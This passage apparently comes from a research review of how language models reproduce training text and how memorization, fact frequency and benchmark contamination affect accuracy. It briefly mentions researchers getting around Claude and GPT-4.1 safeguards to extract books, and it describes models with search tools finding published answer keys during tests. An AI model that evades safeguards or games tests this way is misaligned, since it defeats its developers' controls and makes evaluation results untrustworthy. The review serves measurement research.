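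On average, repeated text made up between 7% (Gemini) and 15% (Claude 3 Opus) of a model's output. Expository writing contained three to ten times as much repeated text as creative writing, depending on the model. The average was over 27% for encyclopedia articles, the closest of the 15 tasks to a factuality test. Half of the stories that models wrote from Reddit writing prompts contained no repeated text. Rates were similar in 72,839 real conversations with older models.

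Some matches are rare, such as "they had to be very careful not to let the German", a string from Claude 3 Opus that appears on only a handful of web pages. Others are clichés, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", from Llama 3.1 8B. In a comparison of news articles, the overlap was almost twice as high when models wrote about real events from before their training ended as when they wrote about later events. The models could not have copied reports of the later events, so around half of the overlap in news writing probably comes from general phrasing or from older articles on other subjects.

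Long matches were rare. About 2.5% of outputs repeated a string of 100 characters from existing text, and about 0.01% repeated one of 1,000. In one case, Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article on black holes.

For comparison, Aerni and colleagues collected 1,000 stories and 1,000 explanations from Reddit and 4,388 film reviews from IMDb, all human-written and posted after the models' training had ended. The median human text had no repeated strings in any of the three groups, while the median for models was as high as 7.5%. Averages were also higher for models, except in film reviews, where the human average was over 7% because some reviewers had plagiarized. Of 135 reviews with at least 80% overlap, 122 were copies of earlier reviews. The comparison did not include human encyclopedia articles, which follow set formulas, so it is hard to know how unusual the models'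 27% is for that kind of writing.

On a subset of the tasks, telling models to write only what nobody could find online lowered the average overlap with existing text from around 16% to around 6% for Llama 3.1, and by at least three percentage points for the GPT and Claude models. A standard assistant prompt that didn't mention originality had a smaller effect. Even with the instruction to be original, models occasionally reproduced strings of 600 to 700 characters. The experiment measured only wording. Checking the facts in answers written with and without the instruction could show whether models need borrowed phrasing to be accurate.

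### Models with published training text

Searching the web is a substitute for searching the training text itself. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, searched the training text directly by studying Pythia, a family of models trained on a public collection called the Pile. They measured the novelty rate, which is the share of n-grams (sequences of *n* tokens) in the output that never occur in the training text. Their human baseline was Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile was complete.

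| Sequence length (tokens) | New in Pythia-12B's output (%) | New in human text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 5 |
| 10 | 93 | 98 |
| 100 | 99 | 100 |

The model produced more unusual pairs of tokens than people did, but it also repeated more long sequences. The comparison reversed at about four tokens, so a researcher could report either result by choosing which sequence length to measure. Many of the long repeats were software licenses and standard code.

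Novelty also depended on the model and its settings. Larger Pythia models repeated more than smaller ones. When Merrill and colleagues halved the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token, the share of new 10-token sequences fell from 93% to 71%. How original a model appears also depends on the human text it is compared with. A quarter of the documents that the Pile's creators had set aside for testing shared a 50-token sequence with the training text, apparently because the collection contains duplicates. The model would have looked highly original compared with those documents.

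Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, avoided committing to one length by adding up results over several. For a text $x$, let $\text{uniq}(x, L)$ be the share of words that do not fall within any matching sequence of $L$ or more words. Then

$$\text{Creativity Index}(x) = \sum_{L} \text{uniq}(x, L)$$

For the Marwick sentence, $\text{uniq}$ is 1/14 when the minimum is five words, 6/14 when it is six, seven or eight, and 1 when it is nine or more. Adding the values for minimums of five to eleven words gives an index of 0.07 + 3 × 0.43 + 3 × 1, or about 4.36 out of a possible 7.

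Professional authors and historical figures scored 66.2% higher on the index, on average, than the models, which included ChatGPT and Llama 2 Chat. The gap was 31.1% for poems, 52.2% for novels and 115.3% for speeches. Training on human ratings, the step that turns a raw language model into a chatbot, lowered the index by 30.1%. When Lu and colleagues also counted close paraphrases as matches, the drop was only 8.9%. They suspect that models learn a style that raters like. If so, much of the extra overlap in chatbots is in phrasing rather than content.

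The index is named after creativity but measures only wording. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to judge expressions in fiction by people and models. The writers considered only about 9% of the most novel quarter of expressions creative. In text by two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2, more novel expressions were less likely to make sense in context. A high novelty score can therefore mean that a model has written something odd, and is not evidence of synthesis.

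Researchers have since run this search on larger and newer models. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, compared the output of OLMo 3 32B with its training text of about six trillion tokens. They also tested two smaller models trained on English and Danish text. They used a faster version of OLMoTrace, a tool that finds matches between a model's output and its training text. The table gives the share of outputs with a match of at least 50 tokens, as a range across the models and corpora.

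| What the model received | Outputs with a 50-token match (%) |
|---|---|
| Everyday sentences | 0.4–0.9 |
| Sentences similar to the training text | 1.4–2.8 |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6 |
| No prompt | 1.9–41.4 |

The 41.4% figure is for OLMo 3, and 72 of the 100 OLMo 3 matches that Barmina and colleagues inspected were coding exercises or code. Such matches are weak evidence of how the model would write a biography. The rates for sentence prompts, which are closer to ordinary use, are low. However, all three models are base models, which have not had the further training that produces a chatbot, and that training could raise or lower the rates.

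A threshold of 50 tokens is about three or four times as long as the one Aerni and colleagues used, which also helps explain the lower figures. It excludes most coincidental matches. The everyday sentences used as prompts were not in the training text, yet parts of them matched it for 6.5 to 8 tokens on average, and in one case for 49. An audit of a small Danish and English model in *Mimir* (2026) used the same threshold and found only two matches of that length with 1,000 ordinary prompts.

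Models can store far more text than they normally repeat. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to get four commercial models to reproduce published books. In their best attempts with the first Harry Potter novel, they recovered 95.8% of the text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They first had to get around the safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1. Most attempts on the eleven copyrighted books they tested recovered 10% or less. These figures are evidence of what some models have memorized, not of how they answer ordinary questions. Hartmann and colleagues point out that extraction finds only what known methods can reach, so a low figure does not prove that a book is absent from a model's weights.

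### Whether more quoting brings more correct answers

None of these studies checked whether the repeated text was true. *According to* (Weller, Marone and colleagues, 2023) measured both quoting and accuracy. It added instructions such as "Answer according to Wikipedia" to factual questions and asked the model for an answer followed by an explanation. The quoting score is the share of the explanation's 25-character sequences, each about five words long, that occur in Wikipedia. Wikipedia articles score 99.9% and other documents about 17%, so 17% is roughly the score to expect without deliberate quoting.

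The table shows some of ChatGPT's results on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions.

| Instruction | Quoting, Natural Questions (%) | Correct, Natural Questions (%) | Correct, TriviaQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8 | 32.9 | 77.8 |
| Use only information attributable to Wikipedia | 37.0 | 33.9 | 76.6 |
| Answer according to Wikipedia | 34.3 | 34.8 | 78.8 |
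| Continue from "Here's a direct quote" | 33.8 | 27.6 | 70.1 |
| Use no information from Wikipedia | 32.0 | 32.0 | 76.9 |
| Use information from Reddit | 26.5 | 31.6 | 75.8 |

In tests by Weller and colleagues, the instruction that produced the most quoting on Natural Questions raised accuracy there by one point but lowered it on TriviaQA by 1.2 points. Asking for a direct quote increased quoting slightly but lowered accuracy by 5.3 points on one set and 7.7 on the other. Across all twelve conditions, the correlation between quoting and accuracy on Natural Questions was about 0.23, but twelve data points are too few to distinguish this from zero.

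Other results in the same study are more favorable. With Text-Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, the first instruction in the table increased quoting on Natural Questions by 14.7% and correct answers by 20.6% compared with no instruction. Asking ChatGPT to answer questions on US tax law "according to" the tax code raised quoting from 4.4% to 13.3% and accuracy from 52% to 55%.

Quoting probably did not cause these gains. In the Natural Questions and TriviaQA tests, the model wrote its answer before the explanation, and the quoting score covered only the explanation. Quotations there could not have helped the model find an answer it had already written. At most, the instruction improved both the answers and the quoting.

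Weller and colleagues also checked 200 answers by hand. They found invented information in 20% of answers with quoting scores below 25%, compared with 6% of those with scores above 75%. The subjects of the questions could explain much of this difference. Models quoted more when the people or things in a question often appeared together in the training text, and they also tend to answer such questions correctly.

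Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024) later changed the model instead of the prompt. In *Verifiable by Design*, they had Llama 2 7B Chat write several answers to each question and trained it to prefer the ones that quoted more of Wikipedia. Its quoting score on Natural Questions rose from 34.9% to 54.5%. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 46.6% to 51.5%. Scores on four general tests fell by 0.7 to 1.6 points.

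This is better evidence of a benefit, because the training rewarded quoting and nothing else about the content, but the gain of about five points is small compared with the increase of almost 20 in quoting. Accuracy on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version also rose, from 30.2% to 32.8%. The model composes no text in that version, so the training seems to have affected more than its quoting. Zhang and colleagues chose Wikipedia because it is mostly reliable, and a model trained to quote a less reliable source could become less accurate.

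### Restated facts and coincidental matches

The share of a model's output that matches a corpus can be higher or lower than the share the model copied, because it includes matching text that the model did not copy and leaves out facts that the model reworded.

For factual writing, the restatements that exact matching misses are probably the larger problem. An encyclopedia article with an overlap of 27% could still have taken every name and date from existing pages. Lu and colleagues caught some of these restatements by also counting close paraphrases. At a minimum match length of eleven words, the gap in novelty between human novelists and the chatbot version of OLMo was 3.7 percentage points with exact matches alone and 16.3 with paraphrases included. But their method compares short stretches of text, so it can miss a fact that a model has moved into a quite different sentence.

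To find out how often a model produces matching text without having copied it, researchers have to remove the text from the training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, did this with models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. They found 50-token sequences in the training data that a model could complete word for word when given the first half. They then deleted those sequences and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40% of them.

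Many of these sequences had near-duplicates that the deletion missed, and some were easy to predict, such as runs of numbers. When Liu and colleagues also deleted partial matches, only about 1% of the completions remained. So most long matches do involve copying, but the model may have copied from a different page than the one the search finds. Short matches are much less reliable evidence of copying. Barmina and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Cooper and colleagues in which OLMo 2 32B completed 10-token endings from documents outside its training text about 24% as often as endings from documents inside it. For 50-token endings, the rates were 0.02% for documents outside the training text and 0.74% for documents inside it.

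## Accuracy and what the training data contained

Text matching misses facts that a model has reworded. To detect these, researchers can count how many training documents mention each fact and check whether the model's accuracy rises with the count. A model that copies facts, in whatever wording, should be most accurate on those its training text repeats most. The training text may also contain the test questions and their answers, which can raise the model's score without improving its knowledge of other subjects.

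### Fact frequency and accuracy

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, made this comparison for two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. This count is only a rough guide to how often the text states the fact. They read 300 of the documents and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

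Accuracy rose with the number of relevant documents in the training data. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were about ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

Kandpal and colleagues checked whether questions about rare facts are simply harder by looking at how well people had answered Natural Questions with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. People did best on questions about the rarest facts, those with the fewest relevant documents, and so did models that received the right paragraph.

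To test whether relevant documents in the training data cause higher accuracy, the team trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a public collection of web pages. They sampled 100 TriviaQA questions from each frequency band, removed the documents relevant to them, about 30% of C4, and trained the model again. Accuracy on these questions fell sharply where there had been many relevant documents. It hardly changed where there had been few, because the original model had seldom answered those questions correctly.

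The second model also had 30% less training, which made it slightly worse overall. Deleting every page that mentions both Dante and Florence also removes much other information about Dante. These side effects may account for some of the drop, but question difficulty alone can't explain the correlation, since both models were given the same questions.

In 2022, Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from the BLOOM models and estimated that a model would need more than $10^{18}$ parameters to match people on Natural Questions about rare facts. That estimate is now outdated, since much smaller models get many rare facts right, at least in multiple-choice form. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2, whose training text is public, on names that appear in that text either very often or exactly once. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

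| OLMo 2 model | Frequent names (% correct) | Names that appear once (% correct) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 86.5 | 53.6 | 32.9 |
| 13B | 87.7 | 60.9 | 26.8 |
| 32B | 92.2 | 68.2 | 24.0 |

If the largest model guessed at random whenever it had not learned an answer, it had learned about 90% of the answers for frequent names and 58% for names that appear once. These estimates are probably too high, because a model can often rule out an implausible option. The search also matched only exact names, so it missed mentions under other names. Even so, the gap narrowed as the models grew, and one mention was often enough for a model to recognize the answer.

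The mix of common and rare subjects in a test can affect the score more than the choice of model does. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Wikipedia alone and tested them on PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying popularity. Their models scored 7.4% overall, but 66% on questions whose subject and answer often appear together in the training text. OLMo-2-1B, which was trained on far more text, scored 13.9% and 74%. Each model scored about 60 points higher on those questions than overall, while the gap between models was less than ten points on either measure.

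A model may also answer a question correctly when it uses one name for the subject and incorrectly when it uses another. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models the same factual questions using different names for the same subject. Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" for Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms. For models with public training text, accuracy rose with how often the text used the name in the question and with how often it mentioned the subject under any name. When the question used the subject's usual name, only the number of mentions under any name made much difference.

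A model that only stored sentences would not benefit from mentions under other names. However, the relationships between accuracy and these mentions are weak. For OLMo 2 32B and usual names, the correlation between accuracy and mentions under any name was 0.11 after Nishida and colleagues controlled for the frequency of the name itself.

### Stored facts and recalled facts

In the most capable models, frequency seems to affect recall more than storage. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested the two separately with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the article's text up to the fact, then had it complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. To test recall, they asked four questions without the text. Two of these reversed the fact, for example by asking which band played its first gig at a particular club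 instead of where Oasis played its first gig.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% without first writing out some reasoning. The share of facts stored differed by only a few percentage points between popular and obscure facts, but the share recalled often differed by more than 25 points.

The recall test is stricter than the storage test, because a model must answer all four questions to pass it but can pass the storage test by succeeding at either of two tasks. Some gap would appear even if recall were nearly as good as storage. The supplied text, about 116 words on average, may also help a model to guess, although Calderon and colleagues chose facts that should be hard to guess and did not allow reasoning in the storage test.

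When Calderon and colleagues allowed models to reason, the models recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly. This makes it harder to identify synthesis by watching a model work. A model that writes several paragraphs before answering may be composing the answer from other facts, or it may be using the extra text to recall it. Models also used reasoning to reach some facts that they had apparently not stored, but this was less common.

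Frequency can also help a model that has not learned the answer. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports that countries mentioned more often in OLMo 2's training text tend to be larger, with a correlation of 0.62 on logarithmic scales. A model asked which of two countries is larger could therefore often be right by choosing the name that appeared more often in its training text. Its accuracy would then depend on that text, even though it had neither copied the answer nor worked it out from the two areas.

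### Distributional memorization

Counting documents can show that accuracy depends on the training text, but not whether the model's preferences among answers match the frequencies in that text. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) measured this match in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*. They called it distributional memorization and defined it as the rank correlation between the probabilities a model assigns to answers and the probabilities estimated from phrase counts in its training text.

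The method starts from what they call task-gram pairs. A program takes short runs of words from each question and each correct answer, and keeps the pairs that are close in meaning according to a separate language model. For translation, a pair would be a phrase and its equivalent in the other language. For a factual question, it might be "Ilse Marwick was born" and "Torvik". If $C(x)$ is the number of times the question phrase $x$ occurs in the training text, and $C(x, y)$ the number of documents that contain both $x$ and the answer phrase $y$, then

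$$P_{text}(y \mid x) = \frac{C(x, y)}{C(x)}$$

If "Ilse Marwick was born" occurs once in each of 40 documents, and 30 of them also contain "Torvik", then $P_{text}$ is 0.75. The two phrases can be far apart in a document, so the measure can detect a fact even when its wording differs between documents.

Wang and colleagues then look up the probability that the model itself gives to "Torvik" after the question. They do this for every pair in the test and compute

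$$\text{Mem} = \rho\left(\log P_{text},\ \log P_{model}\right)$$

where $\rho$ is Spearman's correlation, which compares only the order of the values. It equals 1 if the model ranks the answers exactly as the training text does, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

The analysis covered Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and their training text, the Pile. The tests included TriviaQA, translation between European languages, the exam questions of MMLU, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

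| Task | Correlation with the training text | Change in larger models |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Above 0.35 at its highest | Rises |
| MMLU, subjects that mostly need knowledge | Above 0.25 at its highest | Falls |
| MMLU, subjects that mostly need reasoning | Generally weaker | Falls |
| Translation | Not significant | Models write more phrase pairs that the Pile lacks |
| GSM8K | Not significant | Rankings diverge further from the training text |

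We would expect this pattern if models answer trivia questions by copying facts and translate by applying something more general. But a correlation of 0.35 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in ranks, so factors other than these counts mostly determine the model's preferences on TriviaQA.

The results for the other tasks are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues define generalization as the opposite of distributional memorization, so an incompetent model with random probabilities would also count as generalizing. On GSM8K, a low correlation may therefore reflect inability as much as reasoning, because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the problems.

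In another small experiment, GPT-4o rewrote the instruction for each task to contain either more or fewer phrases that are common in the training text. On TriviaQA, the open model OLMo 7B scored 36.4% with the familiar phrasing and 29.8% with the unfamiliar phrasing. On the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, all five models did better with the unfamiliar phrasing, but by at most 1.6 percentage points, and no score reached 8%. The TriviaQA result fits the idea that familiar wording helps recall, but the GSM8K differences are too small to support much of a conclusion.

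Accuracy can keep improving after this kind of memorization has stopped increasing. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) followed Pythia models through their training. The correlation with the training text peaked and then leveled off or fell slightly, while TriviaQA accuracy kept rising. The paper's version of the measure predicts each token from the longest matching run of tokens just before it. On TriviaQA, that run was four tokens or fewer in 72% of cases. The later gains in accuracy therefore did not come from imitating short phrases more closely, but the models could still have been memorizing facts that span longer stretches of text.

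### The single-occurrence bound

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, considered facts that nobody could infer from other facts, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday. They proved that a well-calibrated model must state falsehoods of this kind at a rate close to the share of facts that appear only once in its training text.

The proof depends on the Good–Turing estimate, an old result in statistics. If 20% of the entries in a large random sample (here, the language model's training text) are items that occur only once, about 20% of the next entries will be items that the sample did not contain.

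Calibration means that a model's probabilities match real frequencies, as when it rains on 30% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. In the example, new text would contain unseen facts about 20% of the time, so a calibrated model must give roughly 20% of its probability to statements it has never seen. Since these facts follow no pattern, the model can't distinguish the true unseen statements from the far more numerous false ones, and nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements.

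In its simplest form, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, the bound is

$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge m - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{true}|}{|\text{false}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $m$ is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by $n$, the number of training documents, and $|\text{true}|$ and $|\text{false}|$ are the numbers of possible true and false statements. The proof assumes that the documents are independent draws from an unchanging source, that each contains at most one such fact, and that none contains an error. It also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which is the formal meaning of "no pattern".

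This version says nothing useful about birthdays. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the third term alone is 300/364, or 0.82. The later version by Kalai and colleagues removes this weakness and also covers models that answer questions or reply "I don't know". With $s$ as the share of the $N$ training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, $E$ as the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and $\delta$ as a measure of miscalibration, it becomes

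$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. For a perfectly calibrated model,

$$0.200 - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 110.5}{10{,}000} \approx 0.200 - 0.005 - 0.015 = 0.180$$

The model must get at least 18% of birthdays wrong. With a miscalibration of 0.03, the minimum falls to 15%. With only a million statements and the same share of single occurrences, the minimum is about 7.7% even for a calibrated model, so the rule that 20% single occurrences mean 20% errors holds only for very large training texts. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated method can keep the error rate to roughly the single-occurrence share, so the bound is close to the lowest error rate such a model can achieve.

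The bound allows a model to get the single-occurrence facts right. A model could memorize all 20 million birthdays and still have an 18% error rate, with every error about someone whose birthday never appeared in the training data. The single occurrences are used only to estimate how many such people there are. The bound is therefore consistent with the results of Ye and colleagues, in which OLMo 2 often recognized the right answer about a name that appeared once in its training data.

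The bound applies to base models, whose initial training pushes them towards calibration, so it does not make errors inevitable in a finished chatbot. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that had a fixed list of questions and answers and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never err. Later training can move a model towards this behavior, though it makes the model less well calibrated.

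Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested this relationship in very simple models trained on facts about films. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0 to 100%, false statements rose from about zero to about 50% of the output. The models also became less calibrated, which the bound allows for. In fine-tuning experiments with invented biographies, repeating 5% of the examples late in training cut false statements by about 40% in a small T5 model. Late repetition made GPT-2 models worse, and they improved only when the repetition came early. Miao and Kearns found that the effects varied too much in size between models for the bound to be used as a formula for predicting error rates.

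A model that guesses a birthday nobody has written down will be right about once in 365 times. Almost all correct answers about facts without a pattern must therefore come from copying, and we can conclude this without searching for matching text. The bound does not cover facts that a model can work out, such as Marwick's age in 1902. Kalai and Vempala stress that there is no statistical reason for errors on facts that follow from rules or that the training text repeats. Models make both kinds of error for other reasons, such as limited capacity or the failures of recall that Calderon and colleagues describe.

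Most claims in an encyclopedia article lie between these cases. A Norwegian surname makes a Norwegian birthplace more likely, and an astronomer probably studied physics or mathematics. A model can guess such facts better than chance, so the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely fails. The minimum error rate therefore drops, by an amount that depends on how well the subject's other facts predict the unseen ones.

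### Leaked answers and ordinary exposure

A test of knowledge is designed for a model that has already encountered the facts in training. If a model's training text contains an encyclopedia article stating that Dante was born in Florence, and the model later answers a TriviaQA question about it, the test has worked as intended. But if the training text contains the TriviaQA file itself, with the question next to its answer, the model has an advantage on the test questions that it lacks on equally well-known facts outside the test, and its score no longer represents what it knows in general.

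A leak does more damage to a test of reasoning. A model trained on the answer to a mathematics problem may reproduce it without solving the problem, so the score can measure recall instead of the synthesis the evaluator meant to measure.

If a share $\ell$ of the questions leaked, and the model's accuracy is $a_{leak}$ on those and would have been $a_{clean}$ without the leak, the score rises by

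$$\ell\,(a_{leak} - a_{clean})$$

If 5% of questions leak and accuracy on them rises from 60% to 95%, the score goes up by 1.75 points. A leak raises the score most for obscure facts, where $a_{clean}$ is low. For facts that appear in thousands of documents, it adds one more copy of something the model has probably already learned.

Evaluators with access to the training text can search it for runs of words from the test. Wang and colleagues searched the Pile for runs of 8 and 14 words or tokens shared with their tests, a method from OpenAI's GPT-3 report, and concluded that the Pile did not contain the tests. TriviaQA accuracy still rose with the number of related phrases in the Pile. Accuracy on a test can therefore depend heavily on how often the training text repeats the answers, even if no questions leaked.

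Overlap searches can also miss leaks. "In what city was the poet Dante born?" has eight words, so a search for runs of 14 words cannot find it unless the match includes surrounding text. Overlap searches would also miss a reworded or translated copy of the question. However, a test question that quotes a well-known passage will match pages unrelated to the test.

When the training text is secret, an evaluator can give the model the first half of a test question and see whether it produces the rest word for word. A match is weak evidence that the question was in the training text if the ending is short or predictable, or if the model could have learned it from a near-copy, as in the deletion experiments of Liu and colleagues.

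A model's ability to complete the answer is even weaker evidence of contamination. The storage test of Calderon and colleagues is a completion test on Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 passed it for nearly every fact. By that standard, almost any test based on Wikipedia would look contaminated, even if the models had only read Wikipedia itself. It is better to have the model complete details it couldn't work out from facts about the world, such as the exact wrong options in a multiple-choice question. A model that reproduces three arbitrary wrong options has very probably seen the test. Failing to reproduce them does little to show that it hasn't, because a model can learn from text it cannot recite.

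An evaluator can write new questions that closely resemble those in an existing test and compare the scores. GSM1K does this for GSM8K. GSM-Symbolic keeps the structure of GSM8K problems but changes the names and numbers. Ye and colleagues ran OLMo 2 on both. The comparison is unusually informative because OLMo 2's developers included GSM8K's training questions in the training text, while Ye and colleagues treat GSM8K's test questions as unseen.

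| OLMo 2 model | GSM8K training questions (% correct) | GSM8K test questions (% correct) | GSM1K (% correct) | GSM-Symbolic (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 80.2 | 74.3 | 66.6 | 65.7 |
| 13B | 85.7 | 81.0 | 74.9 | 76.5 |
| 32B | 90.1 | 87.6 | 82.4 | 83.4 |

All three models scored 5 to 8 points lower on GSM1K than on the GSM8K test questions. Each set has more than 1,200 questions, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If GSM1K is exactly as hard as GSM8K, the results suggest that the models had seen many of the test questions, because scores on those questions fall between the scores for seen and new problems. If GSM1K is somewhat harder, the models may not have seen the test questions. In that case, seeing a problem in training would raise scores by only 2.5 to 5.9 points, the difference between scores on the training and test questions.

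The GSM-Symbolic scores count slightly against the second explanation, since its problems have the same structure as GSM8K's and still produced similar drops. However, changing the numbers can make the arithmetic harder. Practice on the training questions may also have made the models better at GSM8K's style, even if no test questions leaked.

Parallel tests are harder to write for facts than for arithmetic because the training text has to mention the subjects of the new questions about as often as those of the old ones. If the new questions covered more obscure people, accuracy would drop sharply even if the old questions had never leaked into the training text. Kandpal and colleagues found that TriviaQA facts that are common in one large text collection tend to be common in others, with rank correlations from 0.87 to 0.97 across five collections. An evaluator could therefore partly solve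 the problem by matching the subjects of the two sets by how often they appear in a public collection, even if a model's own training text is secret.

Rewording the old questions would avoid the matching problem, but a drop in accuracy could then come from the model's sensitivity to names rather than from a memorized answer key. In a preliminary test by Nishida and colleagues, Pythia-12B answered correctly under one name for a subject and incorrectly under another name for the same subject in 23.7% of question pairs. Questions about events after training rule out both leaked answers and ordinary exposure, so they cannot separate the effects of the two.

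### Answer keys found by live search

A model with a search tool can find the answer key during the test. Researchers often publish their test questions and answers online for others to use, and searching for a question's exact wording may lead to the published answers. Checking the training text will not show whether this happened, and a test written after the model's training ended is just as exposed once it is online.

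The distinction between a leak and ordinary exposure applies here too. A model that opens a biography of Dante and reports that he was born in Florence has copied a fact from a source, as a search tool is meant to let it do. If it instead takes the answer from the TriviaQA file, it is relying on a page that will not exist for the questions its users ask. Both answers are correct and cite a real page, so a checker that tests only whether the citation supports the answer would accept either.

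This kind of leak is easier to measure than one in the training text, because the evaluator can record every page the model opens. Suppose the model opened a page containing the answer key while working on 15 of 500 questions. Even if it would otherwise have missed all 15, the leak raised its score by at most 3 percentage points. To narrow the estimate, the evaluator can block those pages and run the 15 questions again. The model may still find copies on other sites, but blocking whole sites can remove legitimate sources and make the leak look larger than it was.

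## Training experiments with controlled facts

Compared with rare facts, facts that appear often in training text tend to concern famous subjects and come in many wordings, and some are easy to guess. Any of these differences could help explain why models do better on common facts. Counts and the correlations used to measure distributional memorization can't separate the effects of these differences, but researchers can do so by inventing facts and controlling how a model encounters them.

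Suppose a researcher invents 1,000 people, assigns each a random birthplace, and adds biographies of only half of them to a model's training text. If the trained model can name the birthplaces of that half but not the others, the biographies must be the cause, because random assignment makes the two halves equally hard and the birthplaces appear nowhere else. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) adds that no fact in such a set follows from any other, so a correct answer must come from recall. To test inference, a researcher can instead supply facts that together imply an answer none of them contains.

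Training a model from scratch is expensive, so researchers mostly use small models or add the invented facts to an existing model by fine-tuning, which is further training on a limited set of examples. Invented biographies are also much more regular than text on the web. Comparisons within an experiment are still valid, but the accuracies may not carry over to a large commercial model. *How do language models learn facts?* cites earlier evidence that small models trained on invented biographies store and use facts much as large models do.

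### Reciting a biography and answering questions about it

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. A program turned these facts into six-sentence biographies, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a 124-million-parameter model on the biographies alone, fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, and tested it on the same kinds of questions about the other half.

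When each person had one biography, the model predicted the first token of each fact in the biographies with over 99% accuracy, but it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. The table shows how this result changed when the training text presented the same facts in more than one way.

| Biographies of each person in the training text | Test questions correct (%) |
|---|---|
| One, with the facts always in the same order | 9.7 |
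| One, with the facts in random order | 4.4 |
| Five wordings, same order | 41 |
| One wording, five random orders | 70 |
| Five wordings, each in random order | 96.6 |

More repetition did not have the same effect as more variety. A model with 682 million parameters also failed the test after 1,350 passes over single biographies.

Most of the 9.7% average accuracy came from birth dates, which the model got right 33% of the time. The other five facts averaged about 5%. The birth date always came straight after the person's name, so the model had learned to produce it from the name alone, but it had learned to produce the later facts from everything that preceded them.

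Allen-Zhu and Li confirmed this by training a simple classifier to read facts from the model's internal activity as it processed a biography. When the model had trained on one biography per person, the classifier identified the employer only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where accuracy rose to about 100%. When the model had trained on five varied and shuffled biographies per person, the classifier identified all six facts almost perfectly before the text had stated any of them, because the varied text had led the model to attach the facts to the person's name.

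Variety mattered much less when the questions were part of the initial training. A model trained on one biography per person and questions about half of the people correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to studying for a test, because the model first learned the facts from the questions and later connected them with the biographies.

These results complicate both earlier ways of measuring copying. Text extraction can overestimate what a model can use, because a model that recites a passage word for word may be unable to restate a single fact from it. Document counts don't separate repetition from variety. A fact that appears in 10,000 web documents usually appears in many wordings and contexts, so some of the benefit that Kandpal and colleagues found for common facts may come from that variety rather than the count.

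Variety can also help with facts that appear only once. When Allen-Zhu and Li included many varied biographies of some people in the training data, accuracy also rose for people who had only one. Many people are covered this way on the web, which may partly explain why OLMo 2 could often recognize the right answer about a name that occurred once in its training text.

### Measuring wording and facts separately

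The biographies follow templates, and Allen-Zhu and Li's models are tiny. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) used more realistic text and larger models. The team had GPT-4o invent events, outline each one in a structured fact sheet, and write it up as news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. GPT-4o also wrote questions about the events, and the team tested knowledge only with those that GPT-4o could not answer without seeing the document.

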